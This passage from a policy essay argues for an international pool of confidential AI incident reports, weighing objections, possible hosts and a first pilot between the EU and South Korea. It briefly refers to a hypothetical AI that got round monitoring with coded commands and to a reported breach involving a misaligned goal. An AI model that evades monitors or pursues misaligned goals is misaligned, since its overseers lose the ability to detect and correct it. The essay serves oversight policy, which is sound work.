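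| Date | Day | Quarter | Quarter | Year |
| Method | Yes | General type | General type, after repairs | "Got round monitoring" |
| How staff noticed | Yes | Yes | Yes | In general terms |
| Position today | No clear duty to report | Foreign regulators only | No gateway for records | Safe findings only |

Someone who follows the industry could still guess which company a code stands for, so the closed room needs the same secrecy rules as the pool.

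A yearly finding would also come far too late for other developers whose monitors have the same blind spot. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes cross-border reporting for frontier models and cites the nuclear convention on early notification of accidents as a precedent. In this example, the AI Office could warn other regulators within days that monitors may miss coded commands, without naming the company. Article 78 leaves room for such warnings, though lawyers might argue over how much technical detail they could include.

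### Four objections to an AI pool

**Scientists cannot cite evidence that readers cannot check.** This is a serious loss that no procedure fully removes. The UN panel published its first thematic brief in September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. Readers can compare that claim with the public reports from OpenAI and METR, which would be impossible for a breach that remained confidential.

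The panel could still use such evidence openly. It could mark each statement that rests on closed records, give the number of records and developers behind it where that is safe, and say whether a second group of experts reached the same conclusion. It should not rest a main conclusion on closed records alone. They are best used to test claims that already have public support. For example, the panel could be more confident in its account of the Hugging Face breach if the records showed the same combination of causes at four other companies, and more careful if they didn't. Records could become public once the models concerned were out of use.

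**Sharing may deter candid reports.** Wei and Heim agree that the prospect of fines can keep companies from reporting to a regulator. They add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad. They model voluntary reporting on NASA's scheme, which pilots trust partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. India has chosen a similar approach for its national AI incident database, where reporting carries no threat of penalty.

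Much of what deters a developer from reporting an incident exists before any pooling, because the regulator it reports to can already punish it. Pooling the report means more people read it and a plaintiff's lawyer is more likely to obtain it. Members of the pool should therefore agree not to use pooled records as evidence against the company, though they could still investigate with their own powers. This protection would sometimes shield a company that deserved a fine, which seems acceptable for near misses but not for incidents in which people died.

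**A pool of model weaknesses attracts thieves.** A list of safeguards that failed would be valuable to criminals, foreign intelligence services and competitors. Wei and Heim distinguish safety hazards, which people need to share to learn from them, from security vulnerabilities, which are risky to share. The invented incident is both a safety hazard and a security vulnerability.

The best defence is to leave out whatever an attacker could use directly. The pool in the example never receives the command, and the assessment body hears about the method only after the repair. A thief would learn that monitors sometimes miss coded commands, but would still have to find a company that had not fixed the problem. An isolated network would help too. The drawback of leaving information out is that engineers elsewhere learn less from each record. If members would not accept even this risk, they could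 exchange single files instead of keeping a pool. That arrangement limited the damage from the theft at Bulgaria's tax agency.

**A pool without the United States or China would cover little of the world's AI computing.** *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures that put the US share of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters at about three-quarters and China's at about 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. The two governments don't seem to be moving closer, judging by Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

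The objection is much weaker for American companies than for the American government. The AI Office already demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a European file can cover an American model. China is the larger gap, because although a Chinese company that offers a model in Europe has duties there, Europe has little power over one that operates only in China. The pool would have to state its coverage beside every finding, or readers could mistake a lack of findings about Chinese models for evidence that they are safe.

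China might join later. Hatz describes research on nuclear safety cooperation which found that countries need considerable trust to share complex technology, because each side risks exposing its secrets. Categories of failure reveal less than designs, so they would be better to share first.

### Choosing a host

| Possible host | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Nearly universal membership, and the scientific panel | Political pressure, and no procedure for confidential files |
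| OECD | Existing work on AI incidents | China is not a member |
| Network of government AI institutes | Staff who test models | Few legal powers, and weaker American participation |
| EU AI Office | Files, and the power to demand more | Companies would be confessing to the body that enforces the rules |
| Industry sharing centre | Speed | Governments and scientists might see little |
| New agency | Rules designed for the purpose | Years of negotiation |

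Having the UN run the pool would give poorer countries the best chance of a voice. But *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that António Guterres is stepping down as Secretary-General. His successor's plans will matter, because a developer might hesitate to send reports of its failures to an organisation whose leader wanted nuclear-style controls on its products. The UN panel could still read the pool's findings if another body ran it.

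Belfield would build on the institutes' network, which has the right expertise. Rost considers it increasingly nominal since the United States withdrew from joint testing. The network's members also depend heavily on developers' goodwill.

An industry centre would suit urgent technical warnings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks information and incident sharing second among its priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. It considers both industry-led groups and arrangements that include governments. A centre run by developers alone would leave the assessment body dependent, as it is now, on what companies choose to tell it.

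The OECD looks like the best eventual host for the pool. It doesn't regulate AI companies, it already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and it has drafted a common reporting framework. Krawec suggests the OECD's Global Partnership on AI as a home for research on verification, a smaller but related task. China is not a member, which is a drawback, though an arrangement open to non-members could reduce it. Article 78 would still prevent the AI Office from sending confidential records to the OECD, so the OECD could maintain the form and vocabulary while the regulators kept the records.

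### Starting with two regulators

In November 2025, Wei and Heim counted only four jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: China, the EU, California and South Korea. California's list of recipients includes no foreign authority, and China's rules mainly concern illegal content. The EU and South Korea are therefore the most promising first pair, if the Korean authority can legally share what it collects. Singapore could join through its proposed pilot if it sent a regulator.

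Officials on each side could start by filling in the draft form for the Hugging Face breach and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, using only public reports, and then comparing their answers. If they disagreed about whether each event was a near miss or which safeguard had failed, they would need to fix the form before counting any events.

Next they would sign a confidentiality arrangement that other regulators could join on the same terms, as IOSCO's members did, and exchange a few real near misses. Two or three analysts from each authority could study the files together and write one finding for an assessment body. After two years the regulators should ask whether they had learned anything from the joint work that neither knew from its own reports. If they had, they would have a good case for asking their legislatures for a gateway to the OECD. If not, they could go on exchanging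 single files and drop the plan for a pool.
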